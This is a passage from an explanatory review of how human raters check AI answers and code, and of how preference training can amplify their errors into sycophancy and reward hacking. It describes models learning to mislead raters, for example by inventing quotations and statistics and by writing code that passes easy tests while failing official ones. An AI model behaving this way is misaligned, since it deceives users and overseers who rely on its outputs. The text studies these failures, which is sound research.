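Suppose a bug shows on a share q of inputs, and a rater picks n inputs independently at random. Each test misses the bug with probability 1 − q, so the chance that at least one test catches it is:

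1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a bug shows on 20% of inputs, two tests catch it 36% of the time. The official sets averaged about 34 tests, which would almost always catch it.

| Inputs on which the bug shows | 2 tests | 5 tests | 34 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 83% |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 29% |

The student raters rejected about 70% of the wrong programs. If they had done this by testing alone, with 2.4 tests each, the bugs would have had to show up on about 39% of inputs. The students also read the code, so the true share could be lower, but many of the starting model's errors were probably not subtle.

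Raters' tests can do much worse than the table suggests because people don't pick inputs at random. For example, a program meant to find the largest number in a list might start by assuming that the answer is zero, which makes it wrong only when every number is negative. A rater who tries 3, 1, 2 and then 10, 4, 7 will see two right answers, and a hundred more lists of positive numbers won't reveal the bug either. The chance of catching a bug depends on how often it shows on the kind of input a rater would type, and many edge-case bugs never show on such input.

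Even an average failure rate of 20% on simple inputs can mislead. If one buggy program in five fails every simple test and the other four pass them all, a second simple test catches nothing the first missed. The chance of catching a bug with two tests is then still 20%, rather than the 36% it would be if each test had an independent 20% chance of catching the bug.

Raters have good reason to keep their tests simple because they need to know the right answer. The cinema queue could contain 100,000 people, but nobody can work out the answer for a queue that long by hand. A program that is correct but far too slow would also pass a test with a queue of five. The people who wrote the official tests had no time limit and could target such cases, so their tests should catch rare bugs more often than 34 random inputs would.

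### Finding faults by reading

In an early study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave programmers more ways to check an answer. They collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, and found errors in 52% of the answers. They then showed 12 programmers, 11 of them students, pairs of answers to the same question, one from ChatGPT and one from a person. Participants could search the web and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They got through about five questions each in 20 minutes.

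The participants failed to identify 39% of the incorrect answers. All of them ran code from at least one answer, but most also relied on reading through the answer for flaws in its logic. Kabir and colleagues observed that participants often missed errors they could have found only by running the code or reading long documentation. When asked why they had missed errors, seven participants mentioned ChatGPT's thorough, easy-to-read explanations, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise.

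Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. ChatGPT had answered five of the study's eight questions incorrectly, so about 63% would have been wrong if participants had picked among its answers at random. The 77% is also based on only about 20 choices. The study is useful as history, but ChatGPT's answers came from GPT-3.5, so the error rates are of little use for judging current models.

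*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that tested reading more directly. In it, 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, judged AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that checks a program's output and reports an error if the output breaks a stated rule. Researchers have proposed having people review assertions instead of whole programs because there is much less to read.

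Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. In the model of knowing and guessing, these rates correspond to raters who can judge 23% of assertions and accept about two-thirds of the rest. Participants rated their confidence at roughly 4 out of 5 whether their verdicts were right or wrong. Experience did not predict accuracy.

One function in the study returned the items two lists share, each listed once. The incorrect assertion required repeated items to stay repeated, so it would reject the right answer whenever a shared item appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of participants who saw it noticed the problem, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it. The incorrect version works on lists without repeats, which are probably what most readers imagine.

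Written explanations did not help overall. Participants who saw an explanation that left out part of what the assertion required were 54% accurate, compared with 63% for those who saw no explanation. That difference could be due to chance, but the incomplete explanations made people more confident.

Participants took 123 seconds on average to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept an incorrect one. Noticing a problem may cause the extra time, so the difference does not show that making people spend longer would improve their accuracy. In a follow-up, ten programmers described their reasoning aloud, and when they worked through an input that broke an assertion, they were usually confirming a suspicion they already had.

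Eye tracking also casts doubt on time as a measure of scrutiny. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed short Python files containing planted faults. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked longer at passages with this label, up to 60% longer for complex code. The distances their eyes jumped did not change, which suggests that they read in no more detail. The researchers did not score whether participants found the faults, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

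Some faults are hard to find by either testing or casual reading. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions in which only two participants caught security flaws that the task had not mentioned. One of them noticed that an AI-written program for editing user profiles accepted whatever identity a request gave, without checking it, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The program would have passed a test with an honest user. The other participant found further problems by asking the AI whether there were any.

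*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for students. The researchers planted small bugs in some of the AI-written code that 917 students received, and about 90% of the 2,636 sessions ended in success. But a session could include several exchanges with the AI, so this figure doesn't measure the share of bugs that students would have spotted in a single judgement.

People may check programs even less carefully outside experiments. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) collected scientists' accounts of using AI-written code, in which 53% mentioned running the code, 3% automated tests and 2% review by another person. The scientists may have left out checks they consider routine, but running a statistical program once shows only that it produces a number, which may look plausible even if it is wrong.

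### Reviewing code under high volume

Software companies usually have a colleague review each proposed change to the code, called a pull request, before merging it into the product. Reviewers know the product far better than a hired rater would, but AI tools have greatly increased how much code they have to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests made between January 2024 and April 2026 at a software company that set out to double its output with AI.

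The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. By these figures, the number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around 50%. The company relied increasingly on automated review, which covered 84% of pull requests by the end.

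These figures measure reviewers' visible effort, not the share of faults they found, because a reviewer can read carefully and approve without comment, or leave a trivial comment. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging, so reviewers were not simply approving AI-written code without scrutiny.

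Other companies may not show the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for much of it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code, but He and colleagues found no increase.

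None of this measures how many defects reviewers missed. He and colleagues looked at indirect signs instead and found little change. The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed roughly level, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality because reviewers decide what gets merged, and more lenient reviewers would merge more bad code. Reversals are better evidence because they happen after merging, but they occur only if somebody notices the defect and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it. Suppose that 100 submitted changes are defective. If reviewers catch 50 and developers later reverse a tenth of the other 50, there are 5 reversals. If reviewers catch only 25 and developers reverse one in 15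 of the other 75, there are still 5 reversals, even though 50% more defective changes were merged.

He and colleagues treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out defects that take longer to appear. To measure what reviewers miss, a company would need other people to test a random sample of approved changes thoroughly and without a deadline.

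## Which rating errors a model learns from

Raters make mistakes on science questions, long answers and programs, but a model trained on their preferences does not learn every mistake, because some cancel out. Suppose raters vote on which of two answers is right, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right 68% of the time with five raters and about 98% of the time with 101. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 32% with five raters and about 2% with 101.

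Voting doesn't always help, even when raters' average accuracy is above 50%. Suppose raters are 80% accurate on half of the questions and 40% accurate on the other half, where the wrong answer looks better. A single rater is right 60% of the time, and a panel of five is right 63% of the time. Voting removes the raters' random errors but not the errors they share, so a very large panel gets every question in the easier half right and every question in the misleading half wrong, and its accuracy falls to 50%.

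*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies this distinction to raters who work under stress. The effects of stress average out over many ratings if they are independent across raters and have no particular direction, but a persistent shift in the same direction remains after averaging, even when no rater influences another. Correlated errors also make the average less precise. If the verdicts of 100 raters correlate at 0.1, their average is about as precise as that of nine independent raters. The paper proposes a way to test for stress effects but does not measure any.

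### From choices to rewards

A reward model pools ratings too, but across different prompts. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, set out the usual basis for this, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

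P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Solving for the difference gives:

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of preferring A. It is 0 if raters split evenly, 0.20 if 55% choose A, 0.85 if 70% do and 2.20 if 90% do. Training fits the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, so with enough ratings of one pair, the difference in scores approaches the log-odds of the observed split. Adding the same number to every answer's score leaves these differences unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

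The difference between two answers' scores reflects how consistently raters choose one over the other, not how much better they think it is. If answers A and B seem equally good except that A is slightly more pleasant to read, nearly every rater may choose A, and its score will then be much higher.

A reward model can misjudge answers to new prompts by relying on what Ye and colleagues call a shortcut, a feature that correlates with being chosen in the training data but isn't what people want. In their example, most of the chosen answers agree with the user, so the reward model learns to score agreement highly and then misranks pairs in which the better answer disagrees. Rating errors can teach a reward model a shortcut if they correlate with something recognisable in the text, such as length or a confident tone. A rater's occasional misclicks don't create such a pattern.

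### Random mistakes and shared ones

Suppose that a share p of raters prefer the right answer, but each recorded choice has a probability ε of being the reverse of what the rater meant. The recorded share, p′, then satisfies:

p′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

If ε is below one half, p′ stays on the same side of 50% as p, so the flips shrink the reward difference but cannot change its sign. For example, if 90% of raters prefer the right answer and a quarter of the choices flip, the recorded share is 70%, and the reward difference falls from 2.20 to 0.85.

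Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular preference dataset, are wrong. They analyse direct preference optimisation and related methods in a simplified setting, where the training examples form two clusters that call for opposite choices. If the clusters are well separated and there are enough examples, the trained model rarely ranks new pairs wrongly, judged by the correct labels. Its error rate stays near zero for noise rates almost up to one half. At exactly one half, the labels contain no information and the expected error rate is 50%.

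The amount of data needed grows quickly as the noise rate approaches one half. In Im and Li's formula, halving the gap between the two slightly more than quadruples the number of examples required. Clusters that are harder to tell apart also need more data.

Im and Li also consider uncertain raters, who make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. On every pair, these raters are still more likely to choose the better answer than the worse one, so the reward difference again keeps its sign. The guarantee does not cover pairs on which most raters choose the worse answer.

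The earlier model of knowing and guessing shows when that can happen. Suppose a share k of raters recognise the right answer and choose it. The rest cannot tell, and each chooses a convincing wrong answer over a plain right one with probability a. The wrong answer then wins (1 − k)·a of the comparisons. If the raters who don't know choose at random, it wins less than half whenever anyone knows the answer. It can win more than half only if most raters don't know the answer and those raters tend to prefer the wrong one.

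The preference does not have to be strong. The earlier estimate of k for scientists answering graduate-level questions outside their field was 12%. With that k and an a of 62.5%, the wrong answer wins 55% of comparisons, and the reward difference is 0.20 in its favour.

### How training magnifies a small preference

Preference training looks for the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty for departing from the starting model. If β is the weight of the penalty, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) is the probability after training, the best policy is:

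π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means we multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescale the results to add up to 1. A smaller β weakens the penalty, so training can change the policy more.

Training can turn raters' slight preference for wrong answers into a policy that almost always gives them. Suppose that raters prefer a convincing wrong answer to a plain right one 55% of the time, and that the starting model gives each answer half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of the wrong answer after training are the raters' odds, 55 to 45, raised to the power 1/β. The trained policy therefore gives the wrong answer 55% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.1, and 98% at β = 0.05.

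Training magnifies small preferences for right answers in the same way. The table shows this effect at β = 0.1 when both answers start out equally likely.

| Raters | Choices recorded for the right answer | Reward difference in its favour | Its share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% prefer the right answer | 90% | 2.20 | Over 99.9% |
| The same, with 25% of choices flipped | 70% | 0.85 | Over 99.9% |
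| The same, with 45% of choices flipped | 54% | 0.16 | 83% |
| 12% know the answer and the rest toss a coin | 56% | 0.24 | 92% |
| 12% know the answer and the rest lean towards the wrong one | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |

In each of the last two rows, 12% of raters know the answer. That is enough to produce a policy that is usually right if the rest make random errors, but a modest shared preference for the wrong answer among the rest makes it usually wrong.

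The starting model also matters. If it gives the wrong answer only 1% of the time, the same 55% preference raises that share to 7% at β = 0.1 and 36% at β = 0.05. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

This calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' split exactly and that training reaches the best policy. In practice, reward models learn from limited data, and developers may stop training early. A real policy also has many more answers to choose from, so training could lead it to produce one that scores higher than the two considered here. The reward model's scores might be unreliable for that answer, which is how overoptimisation begins.

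The calculation also keeps the reward fixed, whereas developers can collect more comparisons as the policy changes. The new comparisons might correct the error, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that policies and their evaluators often adapt to each other in ways that preserve the evaluators' blind spots. The 88% and 98% figures therefore illustrate how amplification works and are not forecasts for any real model.

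### When training increases agreement with false beliefs

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend this reasoning to all the answers a model might give. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. They assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores, and training that reaches the best policy exactly.

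Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them, and let w = exp(r/β) be the answer's weight in the formula for the best policy. Training changes the share of agreeing answers by:

Cov(A, w) / E[w]

Here E[w] is the average weight and Cov(A, w) is the covariance of agreement with weight, both taken over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive, and sycophancy on a prompt therefore rises, exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting ones. The change for a set of prompts is the average of the changes on each prompt, so sycophancy can rise overall even if it falls on many of them.

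If q is the starting share of answers that agree with the user, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, training changes that share by q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)/E[w]. In the two-answer example, if the wrong answer agrees with the user and β = 0.1, the weights are 7.4 and 1, so the share rises by 38 percentage points, from 50% to 88%. If the starting model almost never or almost always agrees, q(1 − q) is close to zero, so the change is small unless the weights differ greatly.

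When training is weak, whether the model learns to agree more or less often depends only on whether agreeing answers or corrections have the higher average reward. Strong training gives more weight to the highest scores, so a few exceptional answers can reverse the direction. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a simple case. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 3, for an average of 0.3. If half of the starting model's answers agree, their share rises to 55% under weaker training (β = 2) but falls to 15% under stronger training (β = 0.5), which favours the corrections that score 3. Rare but very high-scoring agreeing answers could have the opposite effect.

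The researchers then trace the difference in average reward to the raters. For every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they compute the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, then average the results. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the difference in mean reward, so weak training increases sycophancy when the average is positive.

The average log-odds of agreement winning can be negative even if raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so weak training would reduce sycophancy. Predicting what training will do can therefore require knowing how lopsided the comparisons are, as well as how often raters prefer convincing wrong answers.

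Real choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry model, and Shapira and colleagues bound how much misfit the result can tolerate. An average log-odds of 0.20 in favour of agreement is equivalent to a steady 55% preference. If all the preference probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, that average still guarantees a higher average reward for agreement when the fitted probabilities are off by 1 percentage point on average, but not when they are off by 2 points.

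Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. In the second case, they are trying to reward accuracy but don't know the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this happens most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but did not test it.

#### The experiments and the proposed correction

The researchers tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with the user. The user asked a factual question and either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or responded to a reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, gave the supportive answers the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

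The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts. The result supports the claim that misplaced rewards for agreement are common, but not that these reward models favour agreement in general. The instructions could also have changed the answers' tone and length, which the researchers acknowledge they did not control for. Some prompts fit the definition of sycophancy poorly, such as one where the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue.

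They next tested whether the scores predicted behaviour. For each prompt, they drew several answers from a different model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. As they drew more answers, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher and fell where it had scored correction higher. This was partly expected, since they used the same reward model in both tests, but it shows that a bias measured on one model's answers can carry over to another's. A version of the second model that had gone through RLHF was also more sycophantic than the version before it. That comparison is weaker evidence for the theory, because the researchers used existing versions and did not control the training that separated them.

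Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β·ln(m₁/m₀), or 0 if m₁ is below m₀

Among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the corrected policy is provably the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. In the two-answer example, λ is 0.20, which exactly cancels the wrong answer's advantage and keeps its share at 50%. The correction prevents an increase but does not make the model more accurate. If the raters who didn't know the answer had tossed a coin, training would have reduced the wrong answer's share to 8%.

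Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. To apply the penalty, a developer needs software that reliably recognises agreement, even while a model is being trained against it, and must also know which of the users' beliefs are false. The second requirement is hard to meet on tasks beyond the raters' competence, because nobody may know which beliefs are false.

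### Comparing reward models with people

There is evidence that reward models add distortions of their own to the biases they learn from people, so the amplification may not all happen in policy training. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each one, they had a language model rewrite 100 answers to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite them again without it, so that both versions had gone through rewriting. Three people compared each pair of versions, and the researchers used the majority preference. Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data, scored the same pairs.

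Averaged over the five features, reward models tended to choose answers that exaggerated a feature (the correlation between feature strength and choice was +0.36), while people slightly disliked them (−0.12). The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for list formatting, which people also liked. The reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, so they do not exaggerate every bias.

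Some of the exaggeration may come from how the researchers counted preferences, because they recorded which version scored higher but not by how much. A reward model that had perfectly learned a 55% preference for lists would score every list slightly higher, so it would choose the list in every pair that was otherwise equal. This cannot explain the results for jargon and vagueness, because a reward model that only exaggerated the majority's preference should still agree with the majority more than half the time.

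Reward models may have learned to prefer jargon because it appeared more often in answers that were better for other reasons. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the training data, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. When the researchers isolated the effect of jargon, people no longer preferred it, but the reward models did.

These comparisons use people's preferences as the standard rather than a gold label, so they cannot show which factual errors the reward models learned from raters.

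### Correcting one bias at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases with extra training examples. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the losing answer, and trained the reward models on the new pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the original reward models favoured these two features no more than people did. With only 100 test pairs per feature, increases of this size could also be due to chance.

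Removing one bias may cause a model to exploit another instead. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, four times with no penalty on the length of its answers and four times at each of two penalty strengths. The table shows how the model changed between no penalty and the stronger penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
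|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 80% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Sycophancy and accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions did not change beyond the experiment's uncertainty. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the policy could no longer gain reward through length, so it gained reward by sounding confident. Shorter answers leave less room for caveats, and reward models tend to score confident answers highly.

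The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and pressure to be brief could have reduced accuracy in some other way. Researchers could separate the causes by training another copy with the length penalty but without the learned reward.

A related measurement shows why side effects are hard to predict. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, a length penalty did not encourage sycophancy, although this difference suggests that it might.

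Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, and this check can miss bias that remains. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method for removing length bias on five reward models. Across all prompts together, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones. In three of the four, this bias was stronger than the original bias towards longer answers. On a set of maths problems, choosing the answer with the highest corrected score lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for one reward model.

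They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always show whether a correction worked, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Their proof uses four cases with different starting policies but the same reward model, correction and test answers, so the test results are identical. After training, the correction improves quality without side effects in the first case, improves quality but strengthens another bias in the second, strengthens another bias without improving quality in the third, and only lowers quality in the fourth. The outcomes differ because each policy produces its own answers, which may be unlike those in the test.

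A developer therefore has to train a policy on the corrected reward, or at least use the reward to select among a policy's answers, and then measure correctness and other biases in the output. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting preference training and found that none reported enough to establish a clean success. Twelve reported better results from the resulting policy but did not adequately track the other biases.

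Another option is to correct several biases together. Ye and colleagues' method, PRISM, penalises a reward model when its scores correlate with any feature on a list of shortcuts, and they report that the model then ranks unfamiliar pairs more accurately. This makes a policy less likely to move from one listed shortcut to another, but the policy can still exploit a feature that nobody listed. Some factual errors may also have no recognisable style. If a false statement about a drug has the same length, tone and format as a true one, removing stylistic biases won't help the reward model score the true one higher. That requires ratings from people who can tell the two apart, or other evidence about which is true.

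## Comparing approval and correctness before and after training

The calculations in the previous section show how preference training could favour convincing wrong answers, but finding out whether it does requires training a model. In the basic test, researchers collect one model's answers to a set of questions with gold labels, before and after preference training. The same pool of raters judges both sets of answers without knowing which version of the model wrote which. If approval rises and correctness does not, the gap between them has widened.

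Wen and colleagues ran this test on reading questions and on programs. Their study, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, is the best-known evidence that ordinary preference training can teach a model to mislead its raters. That December, three researchers who had set out to build on the study's code reported faults in the training that they believe produced much of the effect. Both the study and the criticism support less than their summaries suggest.

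### The original experiment

Wen and colleagues used small models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They first trained the reading model to imitate 531 example answers and the programming model to imitate 2,148 reference programs. For each reading question, the model had to choose between the right answer and the most popular wrong one, and argue for its choice.

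They then trained three policies, each on a different reward:

- The general reading reward came from a reward model fitted to 38,716 choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two models and pick the better one.
- The task-specific reading reward came from a reward model fitted to people's ratings of 8,525 arguments about questions from the same reading test.
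- The programming reward was the proxy described earlier, which checks only whether a program passes the two easiest tests.

Raters judged answers to 250 questions for each comparison, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. Approval rose under all three rewards, while correctness barely changed.

| Reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
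|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

These figures let us estimate which kind of error grew, because the gap is wrong acceptances minus wrong rejections and the error rate is their sum. If correctness stayed the same, the share of programs wrongly accepted rose by about 14 points and the share wrongly rejected did not change. Under the general reading reward, wrong acceptances rose by about 8 points and wrong rejections fell by 1. Under the task-specific reward, wrong acceptances rose by about 11 points and wrong rejections by about 5, so greater generosity doesn't explain all of those raters' new errors.

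The false positive rates come from about 100 questions per comparison, which the model got wrong both before and after training. Each rate therefore has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the difference between two rates has a margin of about 13. All three increases are larger than that. The increases in approval are less certain, because with 250 outputs in each group the margin on a difference is about 9 points. The 6.0-point rise could be chance, and the 9.4-point rise is borderline.

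The error rate rose for 76% of raters under the general reading reward, 71% under the task-specific one and 90% in programming, so the result did not come from a few gullible raters. Raters tried at least as hard when judging the trained model's work. On the reading questions they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. On programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

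However, the raters of reading questions had little accuracy to lose. Before training they were right 57% to 59% of the time, and a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. In the earlier model of knowing and guessing, that corresponds to raters who can judge only 14% to 18% of the answers. They had the story in front of them, but at the usual reading times for this test, they could read only a tenth to a fifth of it in their three minutes. For the rest, they had to rely largely on how convincing the model's argument was. The programming result is more informative about lost skill, because those raters' accuracy fell from 69% to 54%.

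#### Training on the gold label

Training might make wrong outputs more convincing whatever the reward. To check this, Wen and colleagues trained additional models on correctness, rewarding the reading model only for right answers and the programming model only for programs that passed every test. Raters judged these models' outputs on 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On the reading questions, training did not reward the model for better explanations, and raters often chose "unsure", which counted as rejection. On programs, raters became more confident and better calibrated. So the choice of reward affects how convincing the wrong outputs become, and the training code could make a model more correct.

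### How the wrong outputs changed

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but its earlier inventions were often irrelevant or made no sense. When asked about the effects of redirecting funds towards open-access journals, both versions chose the same wrong answer, that publishers would gain funds. Before training, the model gave a loose argument about how publishers might spend the money. After training, it produced what looked like quotations, with named economists and sums in the billions, and a rater agreed because of the "statement and statistics".

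Wen and colleagues also found that the starting model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed easily. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their errors in causal reasoning were subtler. When it quoted real passages from the story, it chose ones that seemed to support its answer. Raters accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers with 100% confidence than they had the starting model's.

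The wrong programs changed after training in ways that defeated the raters' usual checks. One of the starting model's programs failed a rater's first test. The trained model's program for the same problem passed all four of the rater's tests, and the rater was certain that it worked. It passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The trained model's solution to the cinema-queue problem was also wrong, but it passed five of a rater's tests. It checked that a position existed before looking it up, so it lacked the suspicious line that had revealed the error in the starting model's program.

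The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, which break a program into named parts, and more branching paths. For one problem, a rater saw at once that the starting model's program had missed a condition. The trained model's program passed fewer of the official tests (32.6% against 58.1%), but the rater could not follow it and accepted it after it passed three tests the rater had written.

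Training on the two easiest tests would naturally produce programs that pass easy tests. The decline in readability needs another explanation, because the reward did not depend on how a program looked.

### What the re-examination found

The critics, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, presented *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* at ICLR in 2026. They argue that this experiment does not show how strongly ordinary preference training leads models to mislead people, though they do not dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to do so.

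They first reran the reading experiment with the general reward, using the original code, and reproduced the automatic part of the result, in which the reward rose while correctness fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues released already answered B 88.5% of the time. If the right answers are evenly split, a model that always answers B is right about half the time, however well it argues.

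A model might do this because the code cut every story after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o classified the shortened version as insufficient in 88.6% of training cases and 86.4% of validation cases. These figures are software estimates, but GPT-4o chose the right answer from the full stories at least 92% of the time, so it could probably detect when the necessary passage was missing.

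During policy training, both reward models scored each argument given only the question and the two options, not the story. The task-specific one also had no access to the story when it learned from people's ratings. Without the story, a reward model can learn what a convincing argument looks like, and perhaps which options tend to be right, but it cannot check a quotation. The policy usually lacked the information it needed to answer, and inventing evidence carried no penalty.

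The programming experiment had a milder form of the problem. The experiment's code cut off problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which affected roughly 30% to 35% of cases (the critics give both figures). It also limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens, too short for some reference solutions. The critics suggest that this limit encouraged dense code, which might explain some of the lost readability. They would still be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the programming result.

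#### Running it again with the whole story

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with three changes. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Llama 2 could not read texts that long, so they replaced it with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the prompts to require the policy to reason before choosing an answer, and to tell both models that quotations would carry a mark showing whether they matched the story.

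With these changes, reward and correctness rose together. The critics report that correctness rose from 36% to 70% in one passage, and from 49% to 72% in another. Guessing between two options would score 50%, so poor reading probably doesn't fully explain the 36% figure. The critics mention that early in training many answers ran out of space before reaching a choice, and these presumably counted as wrong. The improvement in answering the questions is therefore probably closer to 23 points than to 34.

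They also tested the new model and prompts with the old restrictions on access to the story. Correctness stayed close to 50%, so access to the full story accounts for most of the improvement, at least with the newer model and prompts.

The intermediate run also weakens one of the critics' conclusions. They attribute all of the "reward hacking" in the original simulation, meaning that reward rose while correctness fell, to the missing text. But in the intermediate run the text was still missing and correctness no longer fell. Either the new model or the new prompts must have made that difference, and the critics did not test which.

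Their definition is also narrower than the original claim. Wen and colleagues reported that approval rose while correctness stayed roughly level, and the intermediate run is compatible with that pattern. But no human raters judged the wrong answers from that run or the full-story run, so we don't know whether they became more convincing. Close to 30% of the full-story run's answers were still wrong. If those had become more convincing, the false positive rate could have risen even as the model improved.

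Three changes, each either present or absent, give eight possible versions of the experiment. Two are impossible because Llama 2 cannot read the full stories. The critics ran three of the remaining six. Each run took eight specialised processors about three days, and the critics had a tight academic budget. They did not rerun the task-specific reading experiment or train any programming models.

### The reply, and what survives

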